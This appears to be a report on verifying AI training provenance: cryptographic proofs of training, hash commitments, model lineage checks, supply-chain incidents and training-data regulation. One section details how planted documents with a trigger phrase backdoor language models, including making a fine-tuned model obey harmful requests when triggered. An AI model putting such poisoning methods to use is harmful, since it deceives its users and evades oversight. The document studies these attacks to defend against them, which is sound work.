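A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For training, the laboratory would prove that it has a dataset and a set of weights that match its commitments, and that a specified training program produces those weights from that dataset. A commitment is a published value that ties the laboratory to its data without revealing it. The buyer doesn't have to trust the laboratory, an auditor or a chip maker.

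To construct the proof, software expresses the calculation as equations between whole numbers and turns these into polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points. For example, x² + 1 and 3x − 1 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. If the laboratory has made a false step anywhere, a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it, because a false polynomial could match the correct one at only a tiny fraction of the available points. For operations that don't consist of additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the laboratory proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

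The verifier can check the proof quickly, but the laboratory has to do cryptographic work for the whole calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early systems handled only simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees.

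In 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, extended the method to an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving one training step of this classifier took 882 seconds and produced a 1.63 MB proof. (Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes and 1.36 MB, perhaps from a different version.) The system combines the proofs of successive steps to keep the final proof small, but each step must still be proved. With batches of 16, one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR10 takes 3,125 steps, which would take about 32 days to prove at 882 seconds each.

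*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the largest training proof so far, and tested language models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The proof covers the whole calculation for a training step, but training changes only these small matrices. The times below are for a single step on a single example.

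| | Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | One training step | One fine-tuning step | One evaluation of a finished model |
| Size of the model | 10.1 million weights | 13 billion weights | 1.3 billion weights |
| Which weights change | All | Only the small added matrices | None |
| Time to make the commitments | 218 seconds | 554 seconds | 175 seconds |
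| Proving time | 882 seconds | 249 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Verification time | 0.13 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 0.43 seconds |

At 249 seconds per example, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples would take 29 days on one GPU, not counting the commitments. Many GPUs could share the work, and a company fine-tuning a medical model might pay for this. Proving pre-training on trillions of tokens is far from feasible.

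*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof close to what a buyer needs. The proof links the final weights to a public starting model, a committed dataset and a declared training program, including the rules for choosing examples. It would expose a laboratory that secretly fine-tuned on other data. But it would not show how the starting model was trained or whether the committed dataset contains planted documents. The buyer would still need someone to examine that dataset.

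Proving only some of the training steps takes less computation than proving all of them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen parts of a run. If a laboratory cheated in 5% of its steps, checking 60 at random would catch it about 95% of the time. If it cheated in only one step of an 18,000-step run, the same check would catch it about once in 300 attempts.

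*zkLLMPoT* lets a laboratory prove how well its finished model predicts test texts chosen by an auditor. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't prove anything about training. The laboratory has to commit to the model's weights before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to the test. The proving times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial data. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also treat an unusually low loss on a text as a sign that the model had memorised it. This would be a clue about the training data but not proof, since the model might predict a text well because it is formulaic or widely quoted.

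### Comparing the weights with other models

If the laboratory refuses to cooperate, an outsider who has the weights can still compare them with those of known models. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that makes this comparison to test whether two models share an ancestor (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*).

The tool first compares the models' configurations. If these are inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways. One compares how each model's representations of different tokens relate to one another, a pattern that comes from the original training and survives fine-tuning. Another directly compares weights in corresponding layers, which show almost no correlation between independently trained models. The tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A user can compare two models or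 search a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones. The tool classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Judging by the reported error rates, it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a much narrower one with four layers. A developer could make such changes to hide a model's ancestry.

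The tool's configuration check treats models with identical specifications as related without examining their weights. But Help Net Security also notes that independently trained models can share an architecture, so a match based on configuration alone may not mean that two models are related.

The tool can provide evidence against a laboratory's claim that it trained a model from scratch, or reveal a base model missing from a bill of materials. But it doesn't identify the training data. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model on completely different datasets would probably score as related, and two models trained independently on the same corpus should score as unrelated. The outsider needs information from the laboratory to learn about the data.

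### Answering questions about a secret corpus

A newspaper may want to know whether a developer's training corpus includes one of its articles. The developer may be willing to answer but not to publish the corpus. It can commit to the corpus before training by publishing the root of a Merkle tree, and later prove individual facts about its contents.

Publishing the digest of each document instead would reveal too much. A competitor could clean and hash the pages in a public crawl, look for the digests in the laboratory's list, and learn which pages the laboratory's filters kept. The competitor would have to reproduce the cleaning exactly, but many laboratories use the same public tools.

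Salts, the secret random numbers suggested earlier for protecting deleted documents, also prevent this. The laboratory still can't pass off another document as the original, because it would have to find a document and salt that together produce the same digest.

This numerical example of the Merkle proof described earlier uses four salted documents. To keep the arithmetic simple, each digest has two digits, and combining a pair means multiplying the left digest by 7 and the right by 3, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. A real tree would use SHA-256, because anyone could forge a proof with this rule.

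```
document 1 and its salt  →  12
document 2 and its salt  →  38
document 3 and its salt  →  45
document 4 and its salt  →  83

left pair    7 × 12 + 3 × 38 = 198   →  98
right pair   7 × 45 + 3 × 83 = 564   →  64

root         7 × 98 + 3 × 64 = 878   →  78
```

The laboratory published the root, 78, before training. Document 2 is the newspaper's article. To prove that the corpus includes it, the laboratory sends the newspaper the article's salt, its position in the tree, and two digests: 12 for document 1 and 64 for the right pair. The newspaper then makes three calculations:

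1. It hashes its own copy of the article with the salt and gets 38.
2. It combines 12 and 38 and gets 98.
3. It combines 98 and 64 and gets 78, which matches the published root.

If the newspaper's copy differed by one word, its digest might be 39. The next two results would be 1 and 99, and the proof would fail.

The newspaper also learns the digest of document 1. Without a salt, it could hash other public documents and look for one with that digest. The laboratory keeps the salt for document 1 secret, so the newspaper can't check for a match.

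The proof shows that the article was in the committed corpus, but not that the laboratory trained on that corpus. To show that it did, the newspaper would need one of the training checks or a record from trusted hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could connect the proof to this evidence by using a Merkle tree to calculate the value that determines the order of training. The laboratory could then reveal only some of the documents, and the auditor could still check that the order came from the committed corpus.

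### Proving that a document is absent

A laboratory could hide its use of an article by denying that the article is in the training data. To prove that an article is absent, the laboratory needs a hash tree in which each document has a predictable place.

One way to show that a document is absent is to sort the list by digest. In the example, the digests 12, 38, 45 and 83 are already in order. A document with the digest 60 would have to come between 45 and 83, so the laboratory shows that nothing lies between them. But a dishonest laboratory could put 60 at the beginning of the list and still show 45 and 83 side by side, so someone would have to check that the whole list is in order.

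A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by reserving a fixed place for every possible digest. Nearly all the places are empty, but the software doesn't have to store each one because all empty branches of the same size have the same digest. The laboratory proves that a document is absent by showing that the place for its digest is empty.

However, this doesn't work if each document has its own random salt, because an article that isn't in the corpus has no salt, so the newspaper can't tell which place it would occupy. The laboratory can instead use a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that requires a secret key. When the newspaper submits an article, the laboratory calculates its place and proves that it used the right key. The newspaper can check the answer but can't look up other documents without asking the laboratory.

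Near-copies are a harder problem, because even a missing comma moves a text to a different place in the tree. If the laboratory's cleaning software removed a comma from the article, the laboratory could validly prove that the newspaper's version is absent, even though the model trained on almost the same words. A dishonest laboratory could arrange this by adding a space to every document.

The two sides can agree to remove punctuation, capitalization and spacing before hashing. The laboratory could also hash every overlapping 50-token passage to find excerpts. For the assumed corpus, this would produce almost 15 trillion digests and take up about 480 TB, eight times the size of the corpus. Keeping only one digest in a hundred, chosen by a fixed rule such as its last digits, would reduce this to about 5 TB, but short excerpts could then escape detection.

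Neither method would find a translation, or the vet's advice on deworming goats if a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. To look for such versions, an auditor needs access to the text itself and software that compares meaning.

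## Which attacks does a valid attestation stop, and which does it miss?

When software checks an attestation, it compares a file with a digest, a signer with an expected name, or one record with another. It can expose an attack only if the attack causes a mismatch in one of these comparisons. Replacing a file after the publisher has signed it causes a mismatch, but altering it before then doesn't, because the publisher signs the altered version.

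### Files swapped on a hub or in transit

Gan and Ghodsi designed *Sentry* to detect tampering by an attacker who intercepts a file on its way to or from a hub, breaks into the hub, or alters the copy in the user's storage. If the publisher signed a manifest before uploading the model, verification fails in all three cases because the altered file's digest doesn't match the manifest.

The digest has to come from the publisher. If a hub calculates digests for the files it receives, it will calculate a new one for a swapped file, and the user's download will match that digest. Similarly, a hub that signs files on arrival will sign a file that someone altered on the way there. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the publisher's signing machine and the user's checking software are secure.

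After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated whether anyone had swapped its files. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also reports that the company verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

The company didn't explain in its disclosure how it checked, but it published a longer technical report on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that report, the intruder gained permission to change source code. Reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the code or build process, and the published images and packages matched their expected digests.

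The evidence is therefore stronger for Hugging Face's own software, which the company could check against expected digests, than for the models and datasets it hosts. Neither account describes such a check for the hosted files; they report only that the company found no sign of tampering. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the findings "bounded" and warns against reading them as proof that the intruder had no write access. Publishers who signed manifests before the break-in can hash the hosted files again and compare the digests with the manifests to see whether their own models have changed.

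The intruder got in by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's machines. Requiring a signature on the dataset would not have helped, because the intruder could have signed it.

### Forged publishers

Prompt Risk DB lists a case in which a researcher opened an unverified Hugging Face account in a company's name. Employees found the account, believed it was official and joined it. An attacker with such an account could offer customers a sabotaged model that seemed to come from the company.

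A customer who requires a signature from the company's own login would reject the model, because registering a name on a hub doesn't give anyone access to that login. Employees could still sign a genuine model and upload it to the fake account by mistake. Verification would then correctly pass, but would fail if the account's owner later replaced the file.

Checking attestations doesn't stop a malicious publisher who signs under their own name. Cesarano and Monperrus mention that in February 2024 researchers reported roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face containing code that ran on any machine that loaded them. The uploaders could have signed all of them. To keep such models out, a company would need a list of accepted publishers, a scanner, or a ban on file formats that can run code.

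### A corpus altered between approval and training

Suppose a reviewer approves a corpus on Monday, an intruder adds pages to it on Wednesday, and training starts on Friday. If the approval identifies the corpus only as "corpus version 4", no check will fail, because the altered corpus has the same name. If the approval includes a digest of the approved files and the training software checks the files against it before loading them, the run won't start.

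Some pipelines record the digest of what they read but don't compare it with anything. This record can expose an attack but can't stop it, because the run finishes regardless and people find the mismatch only when they compare the training record with the approval. By then the laboratory might have spent millions of dollars on training.

An intruder with enough access could also change the approved digest to match the altered corpus, unless the reviewer signs the approval with a key that the training machines can't use. Comparing digests also catches images that someone has replaced after buying the expired domain that hosted them, if the dataset's publisher recorded the digests before the replacement.

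### Ultralytics: genuine records for malicious releases

Ultralytics makes image-recognition software that developers install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python packages. In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into four releases. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that one of them installed a cryptocurrency-mining program. The attacker altered the software package rather than a model's weights, despite the article's headline.

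Ultralytics published its releases through an automated job on GitHub, which also produced a signed attestation. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted the job's cache, a store of files reused between builds. The job used the cache to build malicious packages, then published them with genuine attestations. The digests matched, the signatures were valid, and the records named the correct repository and job, so a user who checked all of this would still have installed the malicious code.

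The records did help investigators establish that the first malicious releases had come through the project's usual job and not from somebody using an API token, a long-lived credential for uploading packages. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or enter during the build, which PyPI says considerably narrowed the investigation. Investigators later traced the code to the cache.

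The attacker then published a second round of releases with an old API token that nobody had revoked. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. An installer that required an attestation from the usual job would have rejected them, but according to PyPI, tools had not yet adopted such checks. The checks would not have stopped the first round.

SLSA's build level 3 addresses this kind of attack by requiring that builds not affect one another. PyPI similarly advises projects not to use shared caches when building releases. It also suggests revoking tokens that have gone unused since a project changed its publishing method.

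Cesarano and Monperrus describe a later attack on LiteLLM, a library for working with language models. By their account, attackers compromised a dependency in its release pipeline in early 2026 and published a version that stole cloud credentials. They argue that SLSA and in-toto move the problem instead of solving it, because users have to trust whoever issues the record, and an attacker who controls a training cluster can obtain valid provenance for a sabotaged model.

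Rebuilding the package from its public source could have exposed the Ultralytics attack, but outsiders can rarely check a training run this way. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest repeating only the steps before and after training that should always give the same output, such as preparing the data and quantizing the weights. For example, if an attacker altered a cache of token files, repeating the tokenization would reveal the change. Users would then have to rely on an attestation only for the training step.

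### The ByteDance sabotage case

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern was on an advertising technology team. ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). The company accused the intern, a doctoral student, of tampering with code in June and July because they were dissatisfied with how it allocated resources.

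The dismissal and the lawsuit are well established, but the scale of the damage is disputed. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, ByteDance denies that the damage exceeded $10 million and says its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that the company also rejects a claim that the sabotage disrupted 8,000 GPUs.

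But The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the lawsuit as concerning an attack on the company's infrastructure for training large language models. This is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement, unless the attack affected only a research project on that infrastructure.

The intern's alleged method is also unclear. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* repeats an unconfirmed claim that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face's platform and disrupted training for nearly two months. These 2024 reports describe accusations, not court findings.

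TechNode's account of the case concerns code. If somebody sabotages the training code, the weights are already damaged when the laboratory signs them. Gan and Ghodsi say the lack of authentication for datasets and models made the attack possible, which would be true if the intern altered finished files.

Whether approval by a second person, together with logs, would have revealed the sabotage depends on how it was done. These are four possible routes:

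| Route | Would a second reviewer see it? | Would a digest check fail? | What could the logs show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change submitted to the project's code | Yes, but the reviewer might not recognise the fault | No, if the reviewer approved it | Who wrote and approved the change |
| An edit to the copy of the code on the training machines | No | Yes, if the software compares the copy with the approved version | Which account made the edit |
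| Code hidden in a model file that the run loads | Only if model files also need approval | Yes, if somebody replaced an approved file | Who uploaded the file |
| Interference with a job while it is running | No | No | Which account issued the commands |

A second reviewer would have had the best chance against an openly submitted change, but a small fault in how training code shuffles data or updates weights may look like an ordinary mistake. For the second and third routes, an automatic comparison at the start of every job would probably have worked better than a reviewer. If the sabotage lasted nearly two months, as claimed, the comparison could have ended it much sooner.

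The logs would help only if the intern couldn't edit them and they identified people reliably. Someone who takes over a colleague's account leaves the colleague's name in the log. Reliable logs could also help a court assess the disputed figures by showing which jobs failed and how many GPUs each one used.

### Poison that was present at collection

An attacker can avoid all these checks by publishing malicious pages on the web before anyone collects the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents an attacker would need.

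Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 on their scale as noticeable damage, and every model trained with 250 or 500 planted documents exceeded 200.

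Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which becomes an impractical amount of text for a large model. In these experiments the number of documents mattered and the percentage hardly did. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. In the corpus of 15 trillion tokens and 15 billion documents assumed earlier, the share would be far smaller:

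```
250 documents     ÷  15 billion documents   =  1 document in 60 million
420,000 tokens    ÷  15 trillion tokens     =  0.0000028%
```

The planted text would take up less than 2 MB of a 60 TB corpus. A team that read a million documents chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 planted ones. This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for the attack to work, which nobody has tested at this scale. The corpus is 58 times larger than the largest one that Souly and colleagues used with their standard amount of data per weight.

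A correct digest doesn't reveal the planted documents, because they were in the files before anyone hashed them. The web archive and the laboratory can both sign accurate records of what they collected, filtered and trained on, and every check will pass. Removing the planted documents without updating the record would even make verification fail.

The experiments have important limits. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would have to get past the laboratory's filters. A filter for meaningless text might catch gibberish, but it would be less likely to catch a fluent page with a wrong drug dose. Writing gibberish is also a narrow behaviour, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would need more documents.

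They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the realistic fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

Attackers may also target the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but obey them when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A contractor's signed delivery note would not reveal such examples, and the text might look harmless, as it did in the experiments on subliminal learning.

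### Do attestations offer false comfort?

These cases support the argument that attestations can make users less safe. A company that sees a valid signature may skip tests it would have run on an unsigned file. A check that accepted every attested package would have let in the first malicious Ultralytics releases, and would also accept an attested model trained on planted pages. The more companies rely on one build system, the more an attacker gains by breaking into it.

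For this reason, the company shouldn't treat an attestation as approval. The attestation is still worth keeping, because without it the company would have the same malicious file and less information about how it was made. The company should test signed models as thoroughly as unsigned ones, since a valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe.

Attestations can also help investigators after an attack. In the Ultralytics attack, the records quickly narrowed the search. Tan and colleagues expect good audit trails to make investigations faster and more reliable, though they haven't measured the effect. For a model, investigators could compare the records of the last version that behaved well with those of the first that didn't, and start with the datasets and code that changed.

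Signed records also make it harder for a developer to deny later what it did. If a laboratory's signed statement in a public log names a dataset, the laboratory would have to argue that the statement was wrong or that somebody had stolen its key to deny using that dataset. But a laboratory that expects trouble may choose not to make the statement. Cesarano and Monperrus note that voluntarily disclosing a model's origins may expose a company to more legal liability.

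The remaining benefit is being able to find and recall affected models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the image dataset described earlier. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus say nobody could automate these withdrawals because no software connected the dataset to the models that came from it. They partly blame in-toto and SLSA for assuming that each file has a single parent. That seems too strong, since both formats can list several inputs. The larger obstacle is probably that developers don't exchange the records.

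### Recalling one poisoned source from three models

Suppose a gardening forum publishes two releases of its archive. Release 1 is clean and has the digest 31ab…. Release 2 contains 250 planted documents and has the digest 7c20…. A year later, investigators discover the planted documents and need to find the affected models.

A laboratory trained model A on a corpus that includes release 2. Another company then fine-tuned model A on its own clean documents to make model B. A third developer trained model C from scratch on a corpus that includes release 1.

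| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in its training record | Corpus 9a41…, which contains archive 7c20… | Weights of model A (55dc…) and the company's documents | Corpus 62ef…, which contains archive 31ab… |
| Search for the forum's name | Found | **Missed** | **Flagged by mistake** |
| Search for digest 7c20…, including the records of earlier models | Found | Found | Not flagged |

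If the developers published no records, the investigators would have to contact every developer that might have used the archive. In this example, searching by name misses model B, whose own training data never included the forum, and wrongly flags model C, which used the clean release. Searching by digest classifies all three models correctly, but only if the search also traces model B's starting weights back to model A.

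The investigators can then test models A and B with the trigger phrase from the planted documents. If model B behaves normally, they shouldn't clear it immediately, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor without removing it, and the documents may contain a second, unnoticed trigger.

Model C may not be safe either, because its corpus could include a general web crawl that copied the same planted pages directly from the forum. The crawl files would have different digests from the archive, so the search would miss them. To find the pages, the developer would need digests of the individual documents or access to the text. The search would also fail if the developer had used release 2 and left it out of the record.

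The laboratory could try to repair model A by restarting training from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any planted documents. If the software shuffled the 250 documents evenly through a 44-day run, the model would on average have reached the first one after about four hours, so the laboratory would have to repeat almost the whole run. If the laboratory had used the archive only in a final phase, it could keep most of the work, provided it had logged when it used each source.

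The laboratory can remove model A from a hub and warn the company behind model B, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers. A hospital running model B could check its files against the digest in the recall notice. That check would miss a quantized copy, because quantizing changes the digest. Someone using a quantized copy would learn of the problem only if the person who made it had recorded which weights it came from.

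## Do laws, buyers or auditors ask for these records, and how widely are they kept?

The recall of the poisoned forum archive works only if all three developers recorded the digests of their data and shared them. As of late 2026, the main rules on training data don't require this. The EU, California and China require developers to describe their training data or keep documents about its sources, but not to link those descriptions or documents to particular files. The US government used to require its suppliers to sign a declaration about how they develop software, but dropped the requirement in January 2026.

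### The US attestation requirement, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 directed NIST to write guidance on secure software development. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to make agencies comply with that guidance. The OMB director's memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software* (Young, 2022), required agencies to use outside software only if its producer could attest to following practices from the NIST guidance. The rule covered firmware, cloud services and products containing software if the producer had developed them or made a major change to them after September 2022.

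Self-attestation was the minimum. An agency could demand an outside assessment of a critical product and could ask "as needed" for artifacts showing that the producer followed the practices, including a bill of materials. A producer that could not attest to some practice could still sell to the agency if it documented its other precautions and provided an acceptable plan for adopting the missing practice.

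CISA and OMB released the form eighteen months later, on 11 March 2024. A week after that, CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced a website for submitting it. According to Federal News Network, the form's release gave agencies 90 days to collect forms for critical software and 180 days for everything else. The government's data catalogue lists this repository as non-public, so outsiders can't use it to count the companies that signed or to read what they declared.

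CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) put the time needed to complete the form at 3 hours and 20 minutes. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, declares "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently does four things:

- It develops and builds the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login and monitoring.
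- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chains trustworthy.
- It maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities, fixes them under a set policy, and accepts reports from outsiders.

A wilful false statement on the form may be a crime. One form can cover a whole company, and it stays binding for later versions of a named product until the company gives notice that its practices have changed. The form asks for product names and version numbers but not digests, so an agency can't use it to check a file.

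The form doesn't mention training data or weights either. Suppose a company downloads a free base model, fine-tunes it on examples from a labelling contractor, and sells the resulting chatbot to an agency. The company's signature covers the code it wrote. The base model is arguably a third-party component, so the company should record where it came from, but the signature doesn't cover how the model was trained. The contractor's examples may be neither code nor a component. If the agency downloads the base model directly, nobody has to sign, because the form exempts free, publicly available software.

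### From more evidence to no mandate

In his last week in office, Biden sought to make software suppliers support their signed attestations with evidence. Executive Order 14144, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 17 January, stated that some suppliers committed to secure practices but left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities unfixed. It called for contract terms requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations and "high-level artifacts" to validate them. CISA would continuously validate a sample, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results by supplier and software version. The order encouraged the Director to refer attestations that failed validation to the Attorney General.

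President Trump removed these provisions less than five months later in *Executive Order 14306* (2025). The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2025) called them unproven and burdensome and criticized "compliance checklists". The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a broader shift in the order from centralizing cybersecurity responsibilities at the federal level to passing them to industry or dropping them. Trump kept the instruction to update NIST's framework, with a final version due 120 days after the draft, but NIST missed that deadline.

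Young's memorandum remained in force after that order. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the basic attestation requirement still applied and that its future was uncertain until January. On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 update through M-26-05, a new memorandum titled *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought gave three reasons: the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", it kept agencies from developing requirements that suited them, and it did not address the threat from insecure hardware.

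Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may keep using the form and may also write contracts that entitle them to a current bill of materials on request. Vought says the contract for a cloud platform should specify a bill of materials for the live production system. The memorandum doesn't mention AI.

The hardware complaint is fair, but it is a reason to add a hardware requirement, not to drop the software one. The charge that the process was unproven is harder to answer. Neither Young's memorandum nor the January 2025 order contains evidence that suppliers who attested had fewer break-ins, and outside researchers had little chance to find out because the repository was closed.

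SAFECode, the software-industry forum, disagrees about the burden. It "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", since a company with a mature security programme already produces the relevant artifacts and only had to state that it followed the practices. Its main objection was that the form covered too few practices. SAFECode also valued having one declaration that the whole government accepted, and warns that suppliers may now prepare a different package for each agency when they could better spend the time on security. Its view carries some weight because it comes from the industry that had to fill in the forms, though a small supplier without a mature programme might well have found the form harder to sign honestly.

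### What US buyers can ask for now

For agencies that want more than a signature, NIST's guidance under the 2021 order suggests site visits, third-party assessments, continuous monitoring of whether a supplier keeps its commitments, and review of lower-level artifacts. It is unclear whether many agencies will use these options. After the January memorandum, Covington's lawyers said it was uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes.

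The closest federal advice on AI is CISA's guidance on open-source software from the summer of 2026, which CyberScoop traces to the executive order that Biden signed and Trump amended. CISA warns agencies that a developer can release a model under an open-source licence without releasing its training data. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that without the data and the training process, a buyer may be unable to establish the model's provenance or fully assess whether somebody manipulated its development. The guidance advises agencies on what to evaluate before deployment and puts no duty on the developer.

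Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, drafted a contract clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and barred contractors from using AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which speaks for contractors, called the ban overly broad because even US companies use training data from international sources and cloud infrastructure around the world.

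A contractor can't comply with an origin rule, and a contracting officer can't enforce it, without knowing which base model, datasets and labels went into the product. Many fine-tuned models have no such record. Comparing weights, as Cisco's tool does, might at least expose an undeclared foreign base model.

GSA published a narrower version of its AI contract clause in June, and it was still a proposal on 20 July. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe the revised clause as covering contractors that process government data through large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) discusses an exception for trade secrets in the clause's documentation duties.

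### Laws that ask for descriptions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used for training and to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

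The summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The developer names the large public datasets it used and says whether it used licensed data, user data or synthetic data. It gives the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For web pages it collected itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by volume of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

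A laboratory that had crawled 10 million domains would list the million that supplied the most content. The vet's small goat website from the earlier example, with its page on deworming, would probably not be among them, and neither would a domain hosting 250 planted pages containing less than 2 MB of text. The template was written to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest. A list of large sources is useful to them but of little help to someone tracing poisoned data.

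The technical documentation must cover more than the summary, including the type and provenance of the data and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this, but the public can't. Developers of open-source models must still provide the summary, but they are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act does not require a digest of any dataset, so an official who received the documentation would have to ask for more information to check what the developer says it used.

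In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Under its transparency chapter, signatories should protect their documentation from unintended alteration and keep it as evidence of compliance. The safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, includes commitments to keep a registry of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights and to check training data for signs of tampering. The tampering checks would produce records, but each company can choose their form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

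Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the data was collected. The law also covers companies that substantially modify another developer's system, for example by fine-tuning it. It does not set up a procedure for checking the summaries.

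xAI sued California over the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret that the state would be taking without compensation, and that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

China asks for less public disclosure and more record-keeping. Its 2023 rules on public generative AI services require providers to use training data from lawful sources. A national standard in effect since November 2025, GB/T 45654, sets out what providers should keep for each kind of source: the licence for an open dataset, collection records for data the provider gathered, and a contract for data it bought. Under the standard, providers shouldn't use data if the seller can't supply evidence of where it came from. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers rely on it in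 the security assessment they need before launching a service to the public.

An inspector can compare these transaction records with the other party's copy, which makes them stronger evidence than a published summary. But they don't identify files, so a provider could show a genuine contract for one archive and train on another. Providers following the standard must also sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. This may keep out an unsuitable website, but a large, otherwise clean source with a few planted pages would still pass.

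| Requirement | What the developer produces | Who can see it | What it would take to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
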